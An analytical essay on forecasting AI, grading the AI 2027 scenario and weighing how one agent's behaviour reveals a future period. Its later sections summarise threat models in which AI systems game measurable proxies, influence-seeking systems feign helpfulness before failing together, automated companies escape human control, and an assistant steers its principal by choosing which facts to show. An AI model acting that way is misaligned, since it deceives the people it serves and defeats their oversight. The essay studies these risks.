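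A few months after the February grading, Lifland said that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario and that company valuations, which had lagged, were now close to the $1 trillion it gave for April 2026.

### What a single speed leaves out

Measuring the pace of events against a scenario assumes that they are following the scenario's course, and in the chapter on China they have departed from it. Two details held up fairly well, the Chinese companies' lag of about six months and their estimated 12% share of the world's computing power for AI. But the chapter also has the Chinese government consolidating its AI projects, and Lifland and colleagues concede that they would probably have heard if that had happened. Nationalisation is a decision, so it makes no sense to describe a government that hasn't made it as 75% of the way there.

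The most important number in the scenario is how much AI speeds up AI research, since this speed-up turns steady progress into an explosion. It is also the hardest to measure. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company does in one week what would otherwise take a week and a half. This measure scored far below the others, partly because the team decided that its estimate for early 2025 had been too high. Even for programming alone, estimates vary widely. METR's recent study of programmers found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff, asked in April 2026, put their own speed-up at about four times. Programming is only part of research, which also involves waiting for experiments to run.

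An outsider had already tried to grade the scenario in July 2025. *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025) argues that AI agents were behind, although only about 13% of the time until the scenario's self-improving AI had passed. In its discussion, a member of the AI 2027 team replied that all the scenario's authors by then had median dates between about 2028 and 2033. Both the criticism and the reply fit the later gradings, but only three and a half months after the scenario's publication, a short delay in one product could look like a trend.

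The outcomes so far don't show whether AI 2027 or the view that AI is a normal technology is right. Someone who holds the normal-technology view could accept that coding tools improved quickly, revenue soared and general-purpose agents were unreliable. The two views differ mainly about what happens once AI can do most AI research. Similarly, a world population of six billion would have been consistent with both Malthus's and Condorcet's views.

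The two scenarios also erred in opposite directions. "What 2026 looks like", which Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, dated chip controls and AI success at the game Diplomacy about two years too late. "AI 2027", which he co-wrote, predicted faster progress than occurred. A reader who adjusted "AI 2027" for the earlier errors would have moved its dates earlier and made it less accurate.

### Expert panels

Some expert panels have underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the best score any AI would achieve in 2026 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test built from programming competitions. The median forecast was 14%. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, scored 33% on one set of these problems.

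The results for the fast scenario and the slow panel are in different units, so they don't show that the truth lies between the two. Converting 14% and 33% into a pace requires knowing the score from which the experts started, and one set of problems may be easier than another. The panel's figure is also the median of many separate answers to one question, while each number in AI 2027 had to fit a story.

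A survey of forecasters about 2025 allows a closer comparison with AI 2027 because it asked about some of the same things. Its respondents expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the best was 81%. AI 2027 was too optimistic about the same test by about as much. The respondents erred in the opposite direction on revenue, underestimating the combined total for the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. AI 2027 did much better on revenue, with a forecast for OpenAI that was within 10% of the actual figure.

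In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, Epoch AI doubts that forecasters as a group should change their views much after overestimating AI test scores. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 predicted faster progress on the tests than others did. But someone can also expect high scores and still expect human-level AI to arrive late, because they think test scores are a poor guide to real work. Errors in forecasting LiveCodeBench scores therefore don't directly imply errors in forecasting AGI.

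### Incongruent forecasts

One way to make an incongruent forecast is to predict a trend well but forget that people will respond to it. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* gives an example from its writer's own Covid forecast, which was that countries with lockdowns would fare very differently from countries without them. The difference turned out to be much smaller.

For example, using made-up numbers, suppose each infected person normally infects 2.5 others, and a lockdown cuts this to 0.8. A forecaster who changes only the law will predict that the epidemic dies out in the country with a lockdown and explodes in the one without. But in the country without a lockdown, the hospitals fill, everyone soon knows somebody who is ill, and people stop going to restaurants. The number falls towards 1 without a government order. When people relax, it rises until they become frightened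 again. The forecast was incongruent because it combined overflowing hospitals with full restaurants. Correcting it does not settle whether lockdowns were worthwhile. They saved fewer lives than the simple forecast implied, but they also caused less disruption, since people would have stayed at home anyway.

The post finds the same fault in old discussions of AI. Many people debated whether a dangerous system could escape from a sealed computer and reach the internet. They seldom considered that companies would connect ordinary systems to the internet long before dangerous ones existed, because customers would pay for it. They also didn't expect that a program like ChatGPT would make the public and politicians take the subject seriously.

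This may be hindsight, as the post admits, but at least one person had seen it in advance. A commenter, evidently the researcher Kaj Sotala, pointed out that publications from 2015 and 2018 had described the commercial pressure to release ever more capable systems. Another reader joked that the commenter had hidden the point in chapter 22 of a book.

Survey results can conflict even when no respondent is inconsistent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a large survey of AI researchers that gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Companies take time to adopt inventions, but a 69-year gap is hard to picture if the machines are also better than people at organising their own adoption. The surveyors put the two questions to different people,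 so nobody had to describe the decades in between.

A dated story forces its writer to decide what different groups do about the same AI in the same period. The late 2026 entry in AI 2027 covers programmers, investors, protesters and the Pentagon. In the scenario, share prices rise by 30% over the year, ten thousand people demonstrate in Washington, and the Defense Department wants the technology but buys it slowly. A reader can then ask whether ten thousand protesters is far too few.

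Forecasters who think about how people will respond can still get the responses wrong. One reader of the post on Covid and AI suggested that forecasters suffer from "sleepwalk bias", assuming that people will ignore an approaching danger. AI 2027 seems to have erred the other way. Its worst result in the August grading was for how prominent AI would be in the public mind, although the forecasters wonder whether they chose a bad survey to measure this. When Alexander first read the draft, the race with China seemed to him an obvious consequence. A coherent story is useful because it makes such consequences easy to see, but the chapter on China's response is now one of the scenario's clearest failures. The 2021 story made a similar, natural inference about propaganda, that if machines could write fluently, people would use them to deceive. Apart from the export controls, both stories did better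 on technology and money than on what governments and the public would do.

### Planning without a probability

In their review for the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, Sarma and colleagues recommend that officials use AGI forecasts to organise scenarios rather than to set dates to plan around. Like the team behind AI 2027, they use Taiwan as an example. Defence planners prepare for a war there without first agreeing on how likely it is. They look for situations that are plausible, serious and hard to handle, and give priority to those nobody has prepared for.

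They also have little confidence in current methods. Too few forecasts have come due, the standard tests stop being useful within a couple of years, and almost nobody independently checks the influential models. AI 2027 adds fifteen dated numerical predictions that can be checked, but the fullest grading comes from people who wrote it. They have been candid about their errors, but an outsider might have averaged the results differently or refused to drop the old test scores.

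Sarma and colleagues add that a bare probability gives an official little to act on, because an official who knows that an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether a given policy would change that. They would prefer conditional forecasts, such as how the timetable changes under different levels of investment. They also want governments to agree in advance on signs that should make them reconsider. Their examples include AI that completes several-week programming projects without help and AI that does more than half of AI research. A scenario is a good source of such signs because its writer has to specify the order of events.

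Their advice is incomplete, because there are far more plausible and serious scenarios than any government can prepare for, and choosing among them requires at least a rough idea of their probabilities. Planners can also prepare only for scenarios that someone has thought of, and no official in 1800 would have thought of chickens kept indoors with the help of vitamins. RAND's review has a similar limit, since it mostly assumes that investment and progress in AI will continue and does not work out what would follow from a long stagnation. Language models drafted most of its text. The researchers checked the facts and references but acknowledge that several models might share a blind spot.

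### Whether the story misleads

People tend to find a detailed story more likely than the main event alone, as forecasters did in Istanbul, so a gripping scenario may leave readers too confident. Some readers misunderstood AI 2027. In November 2025 the team added a note at the top explaining that nobody knew when AGI would arrive. In January 2026 it published a post about how its members' forecasts had changed, subtitled "Correcting common misunderstandings".

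The note says that 2027 was the authors' most likely single year for AGI when they published, and that their median dates were somewhat later, which the title "AI 2027" doesn't show. The most likely year can be well before the median. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, and leaves the rest for later or never. The most likely year is then 2027, but the median falls in 2029, and there is a 70% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of 2027.

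Lifland defended the scenario's detail in an AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He accepted that vague claims are more likely to be true, but said the team had aimed for the most plausible story it could write at that level of detail. He thought working through specific hypotheses was valuable even when any particular one is unlikely. He also said the timetable had been close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, so they had not picked an extreme date for effect.

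His defence of writing the scenario is convincing, because without its dates and figures nobody could have calculated a pace, and the failure over China would have been easy to explain away. It is less convincing about how readers will understand the scenario. "AI 2027" calls itself a best guess and aims for predictive accuracy, but it also says that it depicts one of many possible futures. Both statements are true, and most people will remember the first. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, wrote in his endorsement that "nobody has a crystal ball", and recommended the scenario for the questions it raises. Printing the probability of AGI by the end of 2027 beside the title would have made this uncertainty easier to remember.

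## What one agent's behaviour reveals about a distant period

AI 2027 follows companies, governments and protesters, but a crystal ball might show much less. Suppose it shows a Londoner in 1800 one woman's working day in an American office in 2000. She arrives at nine, types at a screen, eats a sandwich at noon, types again and leaves at five.

| What the observer could infer | What the observer could not infer |
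|---|---|
| People can make a steady light without a flame | Where the power for it comes from |
| Pressing the keys puts letters on the glass | That the machine also calculates and exchanges messages with millions of others |
| A woman can hold this post beside men | Whether she can vote |
| She is a kind of clerk | How many other people do such work |
| Somebody else grew her lunch | Why typing earns it |

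If the observer could read the screen and saw that the woman was settling claims for burnt houses, he would understand the work itself. In 1800 the Bank of England and the East India Company already employed hundreds of clerks, and London companies had been selling fire insurance for over a century.

He would still not know why her work feeds her. In his own time each clerk depended on a great many farm workers, and he would naturally assume that she depended on just as many. He would not see a farmer, tractor or sack of fertiliser during her day. He would not even see her receive her wages, because her employer pays her by changing a number in a bank's computer. Watching her for a year would hardly help, since the missing facts are about other people.

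### The share of people who farm

Now suppose the crystal ball shows the observer only the share of American workers who farm. It was about 75% in 1800, according to Zaruko's *The Full Picture*, and 1.5% in 2000, according to *Share of US labor force working in agriculture*. The earlier figure is less certain, since HumanProgress' *The Changing Nature of Work* gives 90% for 1790, and the share could hardly have fallen fifteen points in ten years. Definitions also vary. Our World in Data warns that only the early figures in its series for five European countries include unemployed people, but no such difference could account for a fall from 75% to 1.5%.

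In 1800 the United States had three farm workers for every worker in another job, and in 2000 it had about 66 workers in other jobs for every farm worker. The observer could infer from this that farming had become enormously more productive, that most people no longer needed to live near fields, and that a clerk might be ordinary. He would have to rule out that the country bought its food abroad, but he could do so with a trade figure, because the United States exports a great deal of food.

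The farming share can mislead too. According to HumanProgress, 44% of the world's workers were still in agriculture in 1991 and 28% in 2018, so an observer who took the American figure for the whole world in 2000 would be badly wrong. The figure also doesn't show what the other 98.5% do all day. He would need to see some of them to learn that, and the woman at the screen would be far more informative alongside the figure than she was alone.

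Nobody planned the move out of farming. A farmer who bought a mechanical reaper in the 1850s wanted to harvest his grain with fewer hired hands. His neighbours had to buy one too or lose money as grain got cheaper, and the labourers they no longer needed looked for work in towns. An observer who knew only that farmers wanted to grow more might have expected the number of farmers to rise.

### Schelling's neighbours

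In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), the American economist Thomas Schelling modelled how individual choices can produce an outcome nobody chose. He placed 35 stars and 35 zeros along a line in random order, each representing a person. A person is content if at least half of their eight nearest neighbours, four on either side, are of their own kind. Anyone who is discontented moves to the nearest place where they would be content, and the others shift to make room.

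In a smaller version, six guests of kind A and six of kind B sit around a dinner table. Guests are content if at least two of their four nearest neighbours, two on either side, are of their own kind. In each round, the guests who were discontented at the start take turns clockwise, and any who are still discontented when their turn comes move. If two places are equally near, the guest takes the clockwise one.

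| Stage | Seating, read clockwise | Discontented guests | Average number of like neighbours, out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | A B A B A B A B A B A B | 0 | 2.0 |
| The sixth and seventh guests swap seats | A B A B A A B B A B A B | 4 | 1.7 |
| After one round | A B A A A B B B B A A B | 3 | 2.0 |
| After two rounds | A A A A B B B B B B A A | 0 | 3.0 |

The table is round, so the last two As sit beside the first four, and the two kinds are now completely separated. Four guests have no neighbour of the other kind. Yet every guest was just as content when the kinds alternated, and that arrangement would have lasted indefinitely if two of them had not changed seats.

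An observer who studied one guest could learn the rule perfectly and still be unable to predict the seating. That would also require knowing the starting order and having a way to work out how each move unsettles the people nearby. Someone who saw only the final seating would probably conclude, mistakenly, that the As and Bs disliked each other. Schelling warns that one usually cannot infer people's motives from the overall pattern.

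Once the groups have separated, they tend to stay apart. In another of Schelling's examples, people of either colour accept being in the minority if their own colour makes up at least 25% of the neighbourhood. A neighbourhood that starts with a 30% minority can last, but one that starts with 20% loses its minority, and those who leave may tip the balance in the places they move to. After complete separation, nobody will be the first to move into a neighbourhood with none of their own colour.

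The model is much better at showing that such things can happen than at explaining any real city. *The Schelling Model* (2012), a physicist's page of notes, calls it extremely beautiful but says it has nothing to do with how racial segregation in America began. Schelling himself left out organised discrimination and income differences, and suggested that his mechanism might rank only third in importance, behind those two. The possibility is enough for the crystal-ball problem, because an observer who has seen one person can't rule it out. Experiments on role thinking similarly found that imagining each party's wishes told people little about what the parties would do together.

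### Competition among AI systems

In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (2019), an American researcher on AI alignment, describes a disaster that comes from a great many AI systems, most of which do roughly what their owners ask. Forecasters often imagine a single system and try to work out its goals, but Christiano thought this was probably the wrong story.

In the first half of his account, things go wrong because trial and error works best on goals that someone can measure quickly. A police force that uses AI to reduce the number of reported crimes may do so by preventing crimes or by discouraging complaints, and discouraging complaints could be easier. Similarly, companies pursue profit, and politicians pursue the appearance of solving problems. People notice and correct some of these failures until the system becomes too complicated for human reasoning to repair. Many people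 do get richer for a while, so there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

Watching the police force's AI for a day would reveal very little of this, since it would answer calls and file reports. The crime figures would be no better. The share of people in farming was a fairly reliable guide to 2000 because hardly anyone was trying to make it look good. Once powerful systems are working to improve a statistic, it can be as misleading as one agent's behaviour.

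The second half concerns systems that seek influence for its own sake. Developers keep the systems that score well in training, which gives an influence-seeking system a reason to score well. Christiano does not know how often such systems would arise. He sees some hope because developers modify systems gradually and may get well-behaved ones before any is clever enough to fake good behaviour. But if some influence-seeking systems do arise, they will be helpful for as long as that gains them influence. Then, during a war or a serious cyberattack, several may fail together, and people who depend on them may be unable to recover.

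Even without a sudden failure, the number of AIs alone might keep humans from regaining control. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI "employees". By then, he said, almost everyone doing anything in the world would be an AI that did not want humans to reverse the change.

Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, went further and tried to tell such stories without a main character. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) defines a robust agent-agnostic process as one that tends to run its course whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and that person catches up, and who walks in front makes little difference. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may even be easier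 than persuading one member.

His main story begins with software that helps managers run their companies. Companies that let it make more decisions work faster, so others follow. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other, in currencies that governments cannot track, and sell people very cheap goods. By the time people realise that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, nobody can stop them, and the companies use up the farmland, the drinking water and eventually the oxygen. In a second version, software replaces engineers before managers, and in a third, the banks also automate instead of falling behind. All three versions end the same way because slower competitors lose in each of them.

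Critch concludes from this that someone who identifies the pressure can predict, without knowing which company will move first, that machines will replace people in most work. tkgilbert, evidently Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the concept, explained that the concept directs attention to roles and to the structure of a market, such as whether it has monopolies or unions, rather than to particular firms. A forecaster in 1800 could have used the same approach to predict that handloom weavers would have to compete with power looms, whoever owned the first good one.

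The story's ending is harder to accept than its beginning. A fully automated company could still serve its shareholders faithfully, and they would want breathable air. Competition explains why companies automate, but not why automated companies would stop working for anybody. Critch can partly answer this by pointing to pollution, since each company gains from its own production while everyone shares the damage to the air. But governments have sometimes controlled pollution, so his argument also requires them to fail every time. One reviewer who admired the post doubted that companies always make the most efficient change, since large ones can stay inefficient for years and customers may object. Another thought most of the danger lay in AI systems' goals and called the post a distraction from it.

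### A future that nobody picks

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi of the Center for the Governance of AI asks whether competition could determine the whole long-run future. Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Farming harmed people's health, but an acre of crops fed more people than an acre of hunting ground, so farmers usually won when they fought hunters over land. A forecast based on what hunters wanted would therefore have been wrong.

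According to Assadi, three things could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that give a competitive advantage but that nobody wants. Separate states could coordinate well enough to do the same. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that each community could ignore its rivals. If competition always leads to an evolutionary future when all three are missing, the chance of that future is at least the chance that all three are missing. Suppose someone gives world government a 40% chance, coordination 30% if there is no world government, and strong defence 20% if there is neither. The result is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 34%. For the result to fall below 5% with equal chances at each stage, each chance would have to be more than about 63%.

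The calculation depends on the word "always". Assadi acknowledges that many disadvantageous practices survive today, such as the strict regulation of nuclear power. He suspects this freedom is temporary because wealth per person cannot grow forever on fixed resources, and population may eventually catch up with it, as Malthus thought it always did. Rapid invention also keeps changing which practices are advantageous, so competition won't have time to eliminate the others unless invention slows. This argument is reasonable for the very distant future but gives little guidance about the next fifty years, when few people expect invention to stop.

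### The Age of Em

Robin Hanson, who calculated the growth modes, describes such a competitive society in his book *The Age of Em* (2016). The book assumes that engineers learn to scan a human brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer. Hanson calls these copies ems, short for emulations, and asks what standard economics implies about a world full of them.

He works from the whole economy down to individual lives. If a company can copy an excellent lawyer for the price of a computer, it will keep making copies as long as a lawyer earns more than the computer costs to run. Wages therefore fall until they barely cover that cost. This is Malthus's mechanism again, with copies in place of children. Employers want only the best workers, so most ems descend from a few hundred people. Ems run at different speeds, typically about a thousand times faster than a human brain. The economy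 doubles every month or so, and ordinary humans live in retirement on their investments.

One em's day would be a very misleading guide to the em era. Most ems do office work in virtual reality, so the crystal ball might show something close to an American office in 2000. Even the economy's growth would be hard to notice. An em running at a thousand times human speed experiences a month as about 83 years, so an economy that doubled every month would seem slow to grow. Hanson can describe both the familiar office life and the rapid growth because he derived one from the other.

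Some of his assumptions have held up better than others. The book's scenario depends on brain emulation arriving before other kinds of human-level AI, but so far the other kinds have progressed faster. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of a fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has some 86 billion, and emulating one would take more than a wiring diagram. Meanwhile, companies have built very capable AI by training it on text, without scanning a brain.

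Hanson also needs ems to stay recognisably human, because he predicts their friendships, habits and politics from research on people. But Assadi argues that minds employers can copy and edit would quickly evolve traits that work rewards, and might lose any that did not help. He mentions Nick Bostrom's extreme case, in which they are no longer conscious. A third objection is that voters might forbid unlimited copying or set a minimum wage for ems, whereas Hanson mostly assumes that regulation stays too weak to matter. His reasoning about wages would still hold under the first two objections, since it applies to any worker that a company can copy cheaply, but most of the detail about em life would not.

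### Alice's morning

*What Success Might Look Like* begins with a single character, Alice, who runs a company that owns a superintelligent AI called SuperMind. Her assistant, Bob, is a copy of SuperMind. He orders her breakfast from an automated kitchen, then spends several hours showing her models of what the company has been doing. She can't follow the details, but she asks questions, and they settle on some decisions for her to think about over lunch.

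Alice's breakfast is even more puzzling than the office worker's lunch. In 2000 an insurance company paid its clerks because it needed them. In Alice's world AI creates all the wealth, so a reader who sees only her kitchen cannot tell why anyone still feeds her. The answer lies in arrangements that need a separate explanation because her morning doesn't show them. An international body run by humans sets the rules for AI and restrains companies that would stop supervising their AI to get ahead, and no country feels threatened enough to plan a war. Her morning also doesn't show that most people have lost their economic role and look for status elsewhere, or that many of them dislike and fear AI.

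Alice's morning would also look the same if the arrangements had failed. The author says that Charlie, a human whose job is to question AI systems, could not catch one that meant to deceive him. If Bob were choosing which facts to show Alice so that she always reached the decision he preferred, she would still ask questions, he would still change his models, and she would still feel in charge. The author presents the story as a goal, not a prediction, which is fair. But the story assumes that someone has solved the problem of competition, which Christiano and Critch regard as the hard part.

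### When following one agent is right

In 1800, probably the best way to predict what Europe would be like in 1810 was to study Napoleon Bonaparte, who had just taken power in France. An observer would have learned much less from economic statistics about which kings would lose their thrones. For the same reason, if one AI system gained decisive power over all the others, a forecaster should study that system, because competition among the rest would matter little.

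Christiano accepts this, writing that if AI improves fast enough, he expects something closer to the familiar picture of a single system, with the same problems arising inside one laboratory instead of across the world. Yudkowsky's demand for concrete events makes the most sense in that case, because there is one set of actions to describe. According to the grading of AI 2027, the leading American company was barely ahead of its rivals, but even a short lead could become decisive if AI began improving itself very quickly.

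An agent's goals might also determine what happens long after it gains power. Assadi points out that AI systems need not age or die, that they could preserve their goals through error correction, and that people could reset any system whose goals drifted. A government that relied on such systems might keep the same values for as long as it lasted. Someone who knew those goals could predict more about the distant future than an economist could. Napoleon's influence faded much faster than those values might, although France still used a heavily amended version of his civil code in 2000.

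A glimpse of an agent's behaviour is poor evidence of its goals if the agent gains by hiding them. In Christiano's scenario, influence-seeking systems behave exactly like helpful ones until late. To learn such a system's goals, a forecaster would need to examine how developers trained it or what happens inside it.

We have an advantage with AI that people in 1800 lacked, because a company may run millions of copies of the same model, and we can learn a lot about the others by studying one carefully. The office worker was one of many millions of different people. Studying one copy still does not show us what the copies will do together, just as the seating at the dinner table depended on how the guests affected each other, even though they all followed the same simple rule.

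### Ants with human helpers

People would learn little from following a single dominant system if they could not understand its actions. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, tests this by putting humans in the position of the AI. He imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve them, and writes seven short memoirs in the voices of those humans. In each one, the ants have tried a different way of directing their helpers.

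| What the ants' helpers may do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Only tasks that ants understand | They build bridges and spear anteaters, but stand by when disease kills the colonies |
| Whatever gives them the satisfaction of killing anteaters | They farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies |
| Study freely, but act only as before | They identify the deadly fungus and do nothing about it |
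| Only give the ants information | They can tell ants where food is, but cannot explain infection |
| Act on their own theories, but only in ways ants recognise | They lead infected ants away, but may not use an antifungal |
| Anything that leaves the ant hill as it is | They fill other planets with laboratories to protect one species on Earth |
| What ants would want if they understood | A council argues about whether ants would like to travel near the speed of light |

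None of the ants could have predicted the anteater farms, and the humans could not have explained the farms to them afterwards. Conitzer thinks people would be in the ants' position with a truly superintelligent AI. The ants' problem is much harder than the Londoner's because they cannot form the ideas at all. He lacked only knowledge, and could have learned to settle insurance claims himself with a few months of lessons.

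Conitzer admits that the comparison with ants has limits. People design AI, while ants did not design humans. AI might also end up only somewhat cleverer than people, who could then still follow its reasoning with enough help. He doubts this, because quantum physics already seems close to the limit of what people can grasp. That is weak evidence, since people with no intuitive feel for quantum physics still use it to make very accurate predictions. People can also write things down, build instruments and teach one another, so they may be able to follow the reasoning of a much cleverer system further than an ant could follow a human's.

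A weaker party can sometimes predict results without understanding the methods behind them. Someone playing chess against a champion can't predict the moves but can safely predict who will win. Alice's author relies on the same idea, that people need to know only how an AI's work affects the parts of the world they recognise. The anteater farms show how this can go wrong. If the ants judged their helpers by the number of anteaters killed, the farms would look like a success. A count of living ants would show that the helpers were doing harm, even if no ant could work out how.
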